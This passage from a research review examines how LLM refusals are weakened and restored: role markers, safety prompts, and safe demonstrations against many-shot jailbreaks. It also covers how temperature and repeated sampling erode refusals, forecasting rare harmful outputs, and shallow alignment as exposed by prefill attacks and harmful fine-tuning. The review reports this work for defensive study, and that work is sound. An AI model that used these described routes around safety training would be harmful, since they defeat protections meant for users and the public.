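Inserting the marker restored most of the refusals, although it contains no words about safety. In Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the refusal rate above 95% even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The researchers infer that safety training has concentrated signals of harmfulness in the marker. A more general explanation is that the marker begins a new turn, which is where safety training taught the model to refuse. By then the model also has a long harmful answer in its context, which makes the harm easier to detect than from the request alone.

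Asking the model about its own answer restored even more refusals but caused more false alarms. That method presumably also opens a new assistant turn at the end, so the comparison does not isolate the marker's effect.

The probe's near-perfect score shows that the activations contain enough information to separate harmful from harmless text, but not that the model uses this information when generating text. For example, inserting the marker worked less well on a DeepSeek model than on better-aligned models, even though the probe still detected nearly all harmful text. The probe also kept working after further training had weakened refusals. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it flagged more than 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens, and after fine-tuning on harmful instructions, it flagged about 90% in Gemma-2-9B.

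Both versions have limits. Some harmful text may reach the reader before the next check, and the probe requires access to the network's activations, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also turn off the checks.

### What a safety prompt adds

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of safety prompts on eight chat models with about 7 billion weights each. They wrote 100 pairs of "How to" questions. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless question with the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They sampled 20 answers to each question. The table compares results without a safety prompt to results with the official safety prompt for Llama 2.

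| Model | Complied with harmful: no prompt | Complied with harmful: with prompt | Refused harmless: no prompt | Refused harmless: with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Orca-2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
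| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

Llama-2-Chat and CodeLlama-Instruct had extensive safety training and refused almost every harmful question even without the safety prompt. Most of the other models had not had such training, and much of their refusal depended on the prompt. Removing it therefore has a large effect on a model like Orca-2 but very little on Llama-2-Chat, at least when the request is stated plainly.

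On 100 AdvBench requests, the prompt lowered the average compliance rate across the eight models from 49.4% to 10.3%. Mistral-Instruct v0.1 still complied with 62%, down from 86%. The prompt's wording also affected compliance. On the "How to" questions, the same model complied with 20% under Llama 2's prompt, 31% under Mistral's own and 55% under a shortened version of Llama 2's.

The safety prompt reduced helpfulness most in models that already refused harmful requests reliably. Llama-2-Chat refused five times as many harmless questions with the prompt as without it. Its win rate on ordinary instructions, judged automatically against answers from an older OpenAI model, fell from 66% to 47%.

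A safety prompt might help the model recognize harm, or it might make the model more likely to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful. Zheng and colleagues compared the model's activations at the last token of the input. Harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not make them noticeably easier to separate. The prompt moved the activations for both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal, which explains why the model also refused more harmless questions.

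The researchers then tuned the prompt to move harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Average compliance on AdvBench fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of a new set of harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. They adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the network, rather than the words. When they looked up the nearest real words, they recovered almost exactly the original prompt. Much of a safety prompt's effect can therefore depend on details that don't show in its wording. Only someone who can feed these numbers directly into the model can exploit this.

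### Role prompts, task prompts and added examples

Tests that use plain harmful requests understate how much a safety prompt can help a well-aligned model, because nearly all of the model's answers are already safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined AdvBench requests with six known attacks, such as instructions to play an amoral character. Without an attack or a safety prompt, a classifier judged 99.8% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers and 99.0% of Qwen3-8B's to be safe. The attacks lowered these rates to 86.5% and 75.6%.

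The researchers tried two kinds of safety prompt. A role prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant. A task prompt describes its job as giving helpful, accurate and safe answers. Both also instruct the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers added either three benign demonstrations or three safe ones to each prompt. The table shows the share of safe answers under attack.

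| Model | No safety prompt | Role | Role + benign | Role + safe | Task | Task + benign | Task + safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
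| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Each of the two safety prompts helped every model in the table. Qwen3-8B gained the most in its reasoning mode, where it writes out its thinking before answering. That mode was also much easier to attack without a safety prompt.

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The evidence is stronger for the effect on task prompts. Averaged over the five rows, benign demonstrations lowered the safety rate for task prompts by 6.6 percentage points, and safe demonstrations lowered it by 8.7. For role prompts, they report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points, but these averages exclude the reasoning mode, which the task averages include. With the reasoning mode included, the changes are +0.1 and −0.9. Across all four benchmarks, demonstrations slightly lowered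 the average safety rate for role prompts as well.

The proposed explanation is that refusals reinforce the role of a safe assistant, whereas extra text draws attention away from a description of a task. But extra text should also draw attention away from a description of a role in the same position. Length also doesn't explain the pattern within the task prompts, because the safe demonstrations were longer, yet the benign ones did more damage in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-7B-Chat. The study used only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may come from the specific wording.

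Even so, the Qwen-7B-Chat result gives developers reason for caution. Three harmless exchanges, one about the capital of France, made the model's task prompt less effective than using no safety prompt.

### One refusal in the right place

Safe demonstrations have also given mixed results as a defence. Wei and colleagues used them to lower an attack's success rate from 21% to 0%. Against a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, however, Anil and colleagues found that safe demonstrations lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning lowered it to 2%.

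The warnings worked better than the safe demonstrations, but their position may explain some or all of the difference. Anil's team put the demonstrations at the start, with the whole attack between them and the answer, and put warning text both before and after the user's prompt.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position directly in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Their defence is a single safe demonstration, the same for every request and model, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench for Llama-3.1-8B after a long run of harmful demonstrations.

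| Text added as a defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Ten safe demonstrations | 55.0% |
| One safe demonstration, at the start | 58.0% |
| One safe demonstration, among the harmful ones | 42.5% |
| One safe demonstration, after the real request | 4.2% |

The same two sentences of refusal stopped most attacks when placed at the end of the prompt but had almost no effect at the start. This agrees with the recency effect that Dai and Patel found for harmful demonstrations. It may also explain why safe demonstrations worked in Wei and colleagues' short prompts but failed against 205 harmful demonstrations.

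With the demonstration at the end, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stayed low as Chen and colleagues raised the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256. For the headline Llama figure, the paper gives the number of harmful demonstrations as 32 in one place and 64 in another, but the gap between 63.5% and 4.2% is too large for this to matter much.

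A prompt that ends with a refusal leaves it unclear what the model should answer next. Some of the "safe" outputs could be confused replies or repeats of the refusal, since the judge checks only whether the answer is unsafe. This concern is greatest for two attacks that escalate over several turns, where the success rate fell to 0.0% in all four models. However, Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. The model could evidently still find the real request and answer it when it was harmless.

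Chen and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about the demonstration and write prompts to counter it. The defence also depends on the provider adding the last piece of text.

### The price of more examples

Adding safe demonstrations to a prompt can lower a model's performance on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested harmful demonstrations on GPT-5.4, added eight examples of safe behaviour to benchmark questions for three Qwen models that accept images and text. The average score fell from 59.2 to 56.1 for the smallest model, from 72.1 to 70.4 for the middle one and from 79.1 to 76.8 for the largest. Chen and colleagues measured much smaller losses with a single safe demonstration, but they used different models and benchmarks.

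To limit the loss, the researchers trained a separate detector to estimate how likely an input is to produce harm. If the estimate is low, the software leaves the prompt alone, and if it is high, it can refuse. If the estimate is in between, the software adds the examples just before the real request. On the middle model, this lowered the success rate of a text attack from 53.1% to 24.4% and kept the benchmark average at 71.5. Adding the examples to every prompt gave a success rate of 36.5% and a benchmark average of 70.3.

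Some of that improvement comes from the detector, which refuses some requests outright without any change in the model's behaviour. The combination also did not come close to the 4% that Chen and colleagues reported. The attacks in this study used altered requests and images, and the defensive examples came before the request instead of after it. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Surviving training or fresh instructions

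If a short piece of text makes a model refuse again, the model must still have been able to refuse, but its safety training was not necessarily intact. Orca-2 had little dedicated safety training and complied with more than half of the harmful questions, yet a safety prompt reduced its compliance rate to 2%. A model that can recognize harm and follow instructions can refuse simply because the prompt contains an instruction to do so.

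The same doubt applies to the warning that lowered an attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Claude 2.0 may have gone back to what safety training taught it, or it may have followed the most recent instruction. Similarly, a model shown a safe demonstration may be copying the last answer it saw.

Role markers give better evidence that safety training survives, because they contain neither an instruction to refuse nor an example of refusing. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserting the marker worked best on models that were already well aligned, as expected if it restores access to something learned in safety training. A stricter test would insert the marker in a model trained to chat but never to refuse. If that model also refused, the refusals would have to come from ordinary chat training or from what the base model had learned about assistants.

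Whatever causes the restored refusals, the text closest to the answer strongly affects whether they appear. Harmful demonstrations weaken refusals most when placed there, and a single refusal in that position can outweigh dozens of harmful demonstrations. A provider that writes the last tokens of every prompt can use this to protect its model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave those tokens out, so the developer can count only on refusals that the downloaded copy gives without any added text.

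## Experiments that change how the answer is sampled

Even when a model refuses without any added text, the refusal depends on how the software picks tokens from the model's predictions. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal opening 99% of the time and with one compliant opening 1% of the time. The odds of refusal are then 99 to 1. Changing the temperature to T raises those odds to the power of 1/T, so at T = 2 they fall to the square root of 99, or about 9.95 to 1, which is a refusal probability of about 91%.

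Someone who asks once will probably still get a refusal, but the chance of at least one non-refusal grows quickly with repeated tries.

| Temperature | Odds of refusal | Probability of refusal | At least one non-refusal in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | – | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9,801 to 1 | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.95 to 1 | 91% | 62% |

A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, not two. If 100 tokens shared the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of the refusal opening to about 50%, because each of the 100 would become more likely. A top-k of 20 would remove 81 of those tokens and raise the probability of the refusal opening back to 84%. The example also counts every alternative as compliance, but some may begin gibberish or a differently worded refusal. The model also samples every later token, so an answer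 that starts agreeably can still turn into a refusal.

### Seven models at high temperature

Huang and colleagues reported this effect for open models in 2023. Howard and colleagues measured it on three Qwen models, three Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They first ran each of their 2,650 prompts with greedy decoding, and a panel of three judge models voted on whether the answer was a refusal. They then drew ten samples for each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and counted how often the model still gave a coherent refusal to prompts it had refused under greedy decoding.

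At T = 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals remained refusals, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one benchmark to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. The table shows the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
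| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Much of the risk is already present at T = 1.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, ten samples at that temperature produced about two thirds as many failures as ten at T = 2.0. Temperature mattered more for Llama-3.1-8B, whose failure rate rose fivefold, but that model ran with a different cut-off from the others.

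The failures also cluster on a smaller group of prompts, while the model refuses many others almost every time. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at T = 2.0 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had that same chance per sample, about 47% would yield at least one non-refusal in ten samples. The measured figure was 25.1%, on a set that also includes a few harmless prompts.

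Raising the temperature changed the wording of refusals more than their number. The share of these samples that began with a known refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1.0 to 47.3% at T = 2.0, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. A judge that looked only for stock openings would therefore have greatly overstated the number of non-refusals. The panel may slightly understate it. When three of the researchers labelled 50 answers, they disagreed with the panel on five, all non-refusals that the panel had counted as refusals.

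Not every non-refusal is harmful. The researchers examined 31 prompts whose greedy answers opened with an offer of help and then declined. At T = 2.0, 104 of the 310 samples for these prompts were coherent non-refusals, but the judges labelled only 31 of the 310 harmful. When a model's greedy answer was a harmless non-refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its samples at T = 2.0 were harmful.

### Checking the greedy answer first

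People raise the temperature for good reasons, such as getting more varied stories or several different attempts at a problem. Howard and colleagues therefore designed refusal-gated decoding to keep the refusals a model gives under greedy decoding without making its other answers less varied.

The software first decodes greedily and, after each token, compares the text so far with a list of refusal openings collected for that model. If the text keeps matching, the software completes the greedy answer and returns it as the refusal. Once the text can no longer match any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the requested temperature. Because the software discards the greedy text, the sampled answers have exactly the same probabilities as they would without the check.

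The check usually needs only a few tokens because safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. For prompts the model would answer anyway, the check added 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average and lengthened the typical wait by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a complete greedy answer first would nearly double the wait.

At T = 2.0, the method raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining failures came from refusals that opened with words missing from the list. The check missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals for this reason, though about four fifths of the samples for those prompts were still refusals.

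The researchers compared their method with a separate classifier that reads the prompt and switches to greedy decoding if the request looks harmful. The classifier preserved about as many refusals as their method. But on JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, it switched to greedy decoding for 40% to 53% of the prompts that the model would have answered.

SafeDecoding, an earlier method, uses a second model with extra safety training to steer the first two tokens of the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2.0, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from one benchmark to 93.4%, compared with 75.7% for refusal-gated decoding. However, the model answered only 33.9% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests with SafeDecoding, compared with 86.4% with refusal-gated decoding.

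Refusal-gated decoding can only preserve the decisions the model makes under greedy decoding. It adds no protection when the greedy answer is already harmful, and it repeats mistaken refusals that sampling would sometimes have avoided. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests under ordinary sampling at T = 2.0 but only 68.5% with refusal-gated decoding.

### When the verdict changes between samples

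*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently a model treats the same request, without using the greedy answer as the reference. The study gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

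Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's answers that received the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20

A request with 17 refusals, two partial answers and one compliant answer scores 0.85. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that gives a harmful answer all 20 times gets a perfect score.

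The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label. The first four columns each compare five answers at one temperature, and the last compares all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
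| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Labels should not change under greedy decoding, but two sources of noise remain. Graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which occasionally changes the highest-scoring token. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical greedy answers for only 154 requests (17.6%). The judge also gave different labels to identical text for nine of those 154 requests.

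Using three labels also raises the figures. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one label. That share falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal, so many of the changes are between refusal and partial compliance.

Instability was greatest for requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits the clustering in Howard and colleagues' results. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore make a model's refusals look less stable.

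### Why compliance can fall as temperature rises

Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, T = 1.0. This seems to contradict the finding that high temperatures weaken refusal. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become less coherent and so failed to address the request. Top-p and top-k were both off, so the model could sample any token, however unlikely, but the study did not count incoherent answers separately.

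Compliance could also fall without any loss of coherence. If a model gives a compliant opening a probability of 60% and a refusal opening 40%, greedy decoding always complies, sampling at T = 1 complies 60% of the time, and sampling at T = 2 complies about 55% of the time. Raising the temperature makes the likelier response less certain, whether it is a refusal or an answer. Whether total compliance rises or falls depends on how many requests the model is likely to refuse and how many it is likely to answer. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests under greedy decoding and answers the other 100. If sampling turns 3% of the refusals into answers and 40% of the answers into refusals, the number of answers falls from 100 to 87.

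Howard and colleagues' main measure can't detect such a fall, because it starts with prompts that the model refused. Their supplementary results cover all the prompts that a model should refuse. On XSTest, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% of these prompts under greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2.0, even though it lost 5.5% of its greedy refusals. But the refusal rate fell in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 9.6 percentage points, although degenerate text accounts for part of the largest fall.

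The two studies also cover different temperatures. Larsen tested only up to 1.0, where every model tested by Howard and colleagues kept at least 94% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding on each benchmark. With so few refusals lost, changes from compliance to refusal could easily outnumber them. Some answers that stopped counting as compliance may also have become partial compliance rather than refusals.

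In both studies, higher temperatures made a model's decisions less consistent. A lower average compliance rate helps an operator who gives one answer per request, but it does not protect against someone who can ask again, because a less certain refusal is more likely to become compliance on another try.

### Temperature compared with top-p and top-k

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied all three settings in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, PreSafe, trains reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they write out their thinking. The researchers tested two models trained this way on StrongREJECT's requests and on the harder WildJailbreak set.

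The attack success rate tended to rise as temperature, top-p and top-k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, and on WildJailbreak the rate climbed steeply for both models at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, though safety still declined at very high values.

The settings interact, which may explain part of this ranking. In the two-option example, the refusal opening has a probability of 91% even at T = 2. If the software applies the temperature first, a top-p of 0.9 would leave only that opening, while a top-p of 0.95 would also keep the compliant alternative. Because temperature changes the probabilities, the same cut-off can block an alternative at one temperature and admit it at another. At a low temperature, unlikely tokens have so little probability that relaxing the cut-off hardly matters.

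The default temperature in the PreSafe evaluation was 0.6. If the researchers kept it there while varying top-p and top-k, those two settings could not have made much difference. The ranking of the settings might change at T = 2 and might not hold for models without PreSafe training.

### What a single answer misses

Most safety benchmarks run each prompt once, often at temperature zero, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). Such a test cannot distinguish a model that always refuses from one that refuses most of the time.

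*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, sampling 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0 with no attack. Compared with sampling one answer per request, this increased the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of between 6 and 60. The safety ranking of the models could also change, so the model that looks safest after one answer may not be the safest after thousands.

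With that many answers, a judge's rare mistakes matter. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers. A count of requests with at least one flag is therefore an upper estimate unless someone checks the flagged answers.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the most common label among five for 98.7% of requests under greedy decoding and 90.3% at T = 1.0. Using three answers raised the T = 1.0 figure to 94.8%. A majority vote shows how a model usually responds, but it discards the rare harmful answers that matter for safety. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sampled, three samples will include no harmful answers 97% of the time.

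Larsen also estimates that a user would need a median of two tries to get a compliant answer. That median covers only the 454 of 3,504 model-request pairs for which at least one of the 20 answers complied. It includes requests that the model complied with nearly every time, so it is a poor guide to requests that the model usually refuses.

Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request and found failures that single answers had missed. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less probable without ruling them out. In a narrow sense this is true of every such model, because the softmax function gives each token a probability above zero, so no text is impossible unless a cut-off excludes it. The practical risk depends on how small the probability is. A harmful answer with a 1% chance will usually appear within a few hundred tries, while one with a one-in-a-trillion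 chance will almost certainly never appear.

### Easy and hard requests

The success rate after many tries depends on how the risk is distributed among requests. Suppose half the requests in a test produce a harmful answer on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.01%. The table compares this mixture with a test in which every request has the mixture's average risk, about 5%.

| Tries per request | Mixture: requests with a harmful answer | Equal risk: requests with a harmful answer |
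|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 100% |

The rate for the mixture barely changes between 100 and 1,000 tries. A tester who stopped in that range might conclude that the remaining requests were safe.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For a single request with a success probability of p per try, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Yet earlier experiments had found that the average success rate over many requests follows a much slower power law:

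−log(average success rate after k tries) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. If b is 0.5, for example, halving the left-hand side takes four times as many tries.

The researchers proved that the average chance of failure follows a power law when the test contains enough requests with a success probability close to zero. Specifically, the density of requests near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b − 1). As the number of tries grows, the easy requests succeed and the average depends on harder and harder ones. Results for 159 HarmBench requests matched this. The chance of failure fell exponentially for each request, while the average followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so no group of very hard requests slowed the fall in the average. The attack in these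 experiments changed the prompt slightly on each try, but the mathematics is the same for repeated samples from one prompt.

Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent b drifts upward with more tries, and that temperature affects only part of what keeps a model from giving a harmful answer.

### Forecasting rare failures

A company cannot run a billion test prompts before releasing a model, but a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance per request has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate such risks from small tests.

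Their starting point is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even though one has a risk of 1% and the other a risk of one in a billion. The elicitation probability captures this difference, and the total risk from n queries follows from it:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

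Often, most of this risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The researchers therefore forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. These points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, even if the test had only 1,000 queries.

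To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. In most experiments they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this with one run of the network. This probability is only a proxy for the chance of any useful harmful answer, which could be worded in many ways.

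When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the highest-risk query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems.

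The forecasts are based on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can make them inaccurate. They also assume that real users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test. A new style of attack would violate that assumption. A change in decoding settings might too, because a query's elicitation probability can differ greatly between T = 1 and T = 2.

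## Token-by-token comparisons of aligned models and their base versions

Sampling can turn a refusal into a harmful answer because the first few tokens strongly affect the rest. To see where safety training changes an answer, researchers give the same text to an aligned model and its base version and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token.

### The argument for shallow alignment

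The probability that a model answers a request x with a harmful answer h is a product of two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose a base model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has done so, completes the answer with probability 0.9. The probability of a full harmful answer is then 0.45. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But anyone who supplies the first token still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

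Qi and colleagues argue that current safety training works much like this, and they call the result shallow safety alignment. Their argument has four steps:

1. Aligned models begin nearly all their refusals with a few stock phrases.
2. After such a phrase, even a base model usually goes on to refuse. Changing the first tokens is therefore enough to pass an ordinary safety test.
3. Aligned models do differ from their base versions mainly in the first tokens.
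4. If something replaces the refusal opening, the aligned model will therefore continue much as its base version would.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests with the stock phrase "I cannot" or "I apologize". The aligned Gemma-7B opened 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

### Giving a base model a refusal opening

Qi and colleagues tested whether an opening is enough by fixing the first words of the base models' answers and letting the models continue. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that led to harmful output.

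| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The most explicit opening made both base models about as safe as aligned models on this test. Refusals are common in ordinary text, so a base model has already learned how they continue.

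The shorter refusal openings were less effective at preventing harmful output. After "I cannot", the base version of Llama still produced harmful output for 16.4% of requests, while the aligned version produced none. Safety training must therefore have changed the model's predictions for some later tokens too, at least in answers that begin as refusals.

The experiment also started every response with the same words, so it does not show that a base model can distinguish which requests to refuse. A model that always began with "I apologize, but I cannot" would be safe but useless, because it would refuse harmless requests too. Safety training has to make the opening depend on the request, which may be harder to learn than the phrase itself.

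### Measuring the difference at each token

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single position in an answer, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token.

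Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 2.22. If the response already contains several harmful tokens, and the aligned model now gives a refusal token 12% while the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.002.

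The measurement requires harmful answers, which aligned models seldom write. Qi and colleagues generated one for each of the 330 requests with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then gave both models the request and the harmful answer up to each position, and computed the divergence between their predictions for the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

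Safety training may not be the only cause of this pattern, since chat training also teaches a model how to open an ordinary answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of base and aligned models at each token of the aligned model's answers to 1,000 general instructions. The predictions again diverged less at later positions in the answer.

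Text also becomes easier to predict as it goes on. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at around 0.5. When an aligned model and its base version both give the next token a fairly high probability, those probabilities have less room to differ.

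A better control would be a model with the same chat training but no safety training, because this would remove most differences in style and predictability from the comparison.

### Supplying the first harmful tokens

Qi and colleagues used prefilling to test the argument through behaviour instead of probabilities. They started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the opening tokens of each of the same harmful answers and let the model continue. The attack success rate was near zero without a prefill and rose to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

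Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, as expected if alignment is shallow. But the rate then levelled off below the 68.6% that the base model reached without any harmful tokens supplied. Safety training evidently has some effect beyond the opening, since 40 harmful tokens should otherwise have brought the aligned model at least to the base model's rate.

Zhang and colleagues showed the same weakness in gpt-oss and other newer open models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that prefilling worked on all 50 open models they tested, and that larger models were generally no more resistant.

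Harmful fine-tuning follows a similar pattern. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the first tokens had the largest errors and produced the largest updates to the weights. After a few updates, the model's probabilities had changed most at those positions. They then repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens. The attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curves because it shows that limiting changes to the first few tokens prevents most of the damage.

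### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how models are trained. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates answers written by people, who do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for its own answers. Once it always refuses at the first token, it never produces a harmful opening, so it never gets a low score for continuing one.

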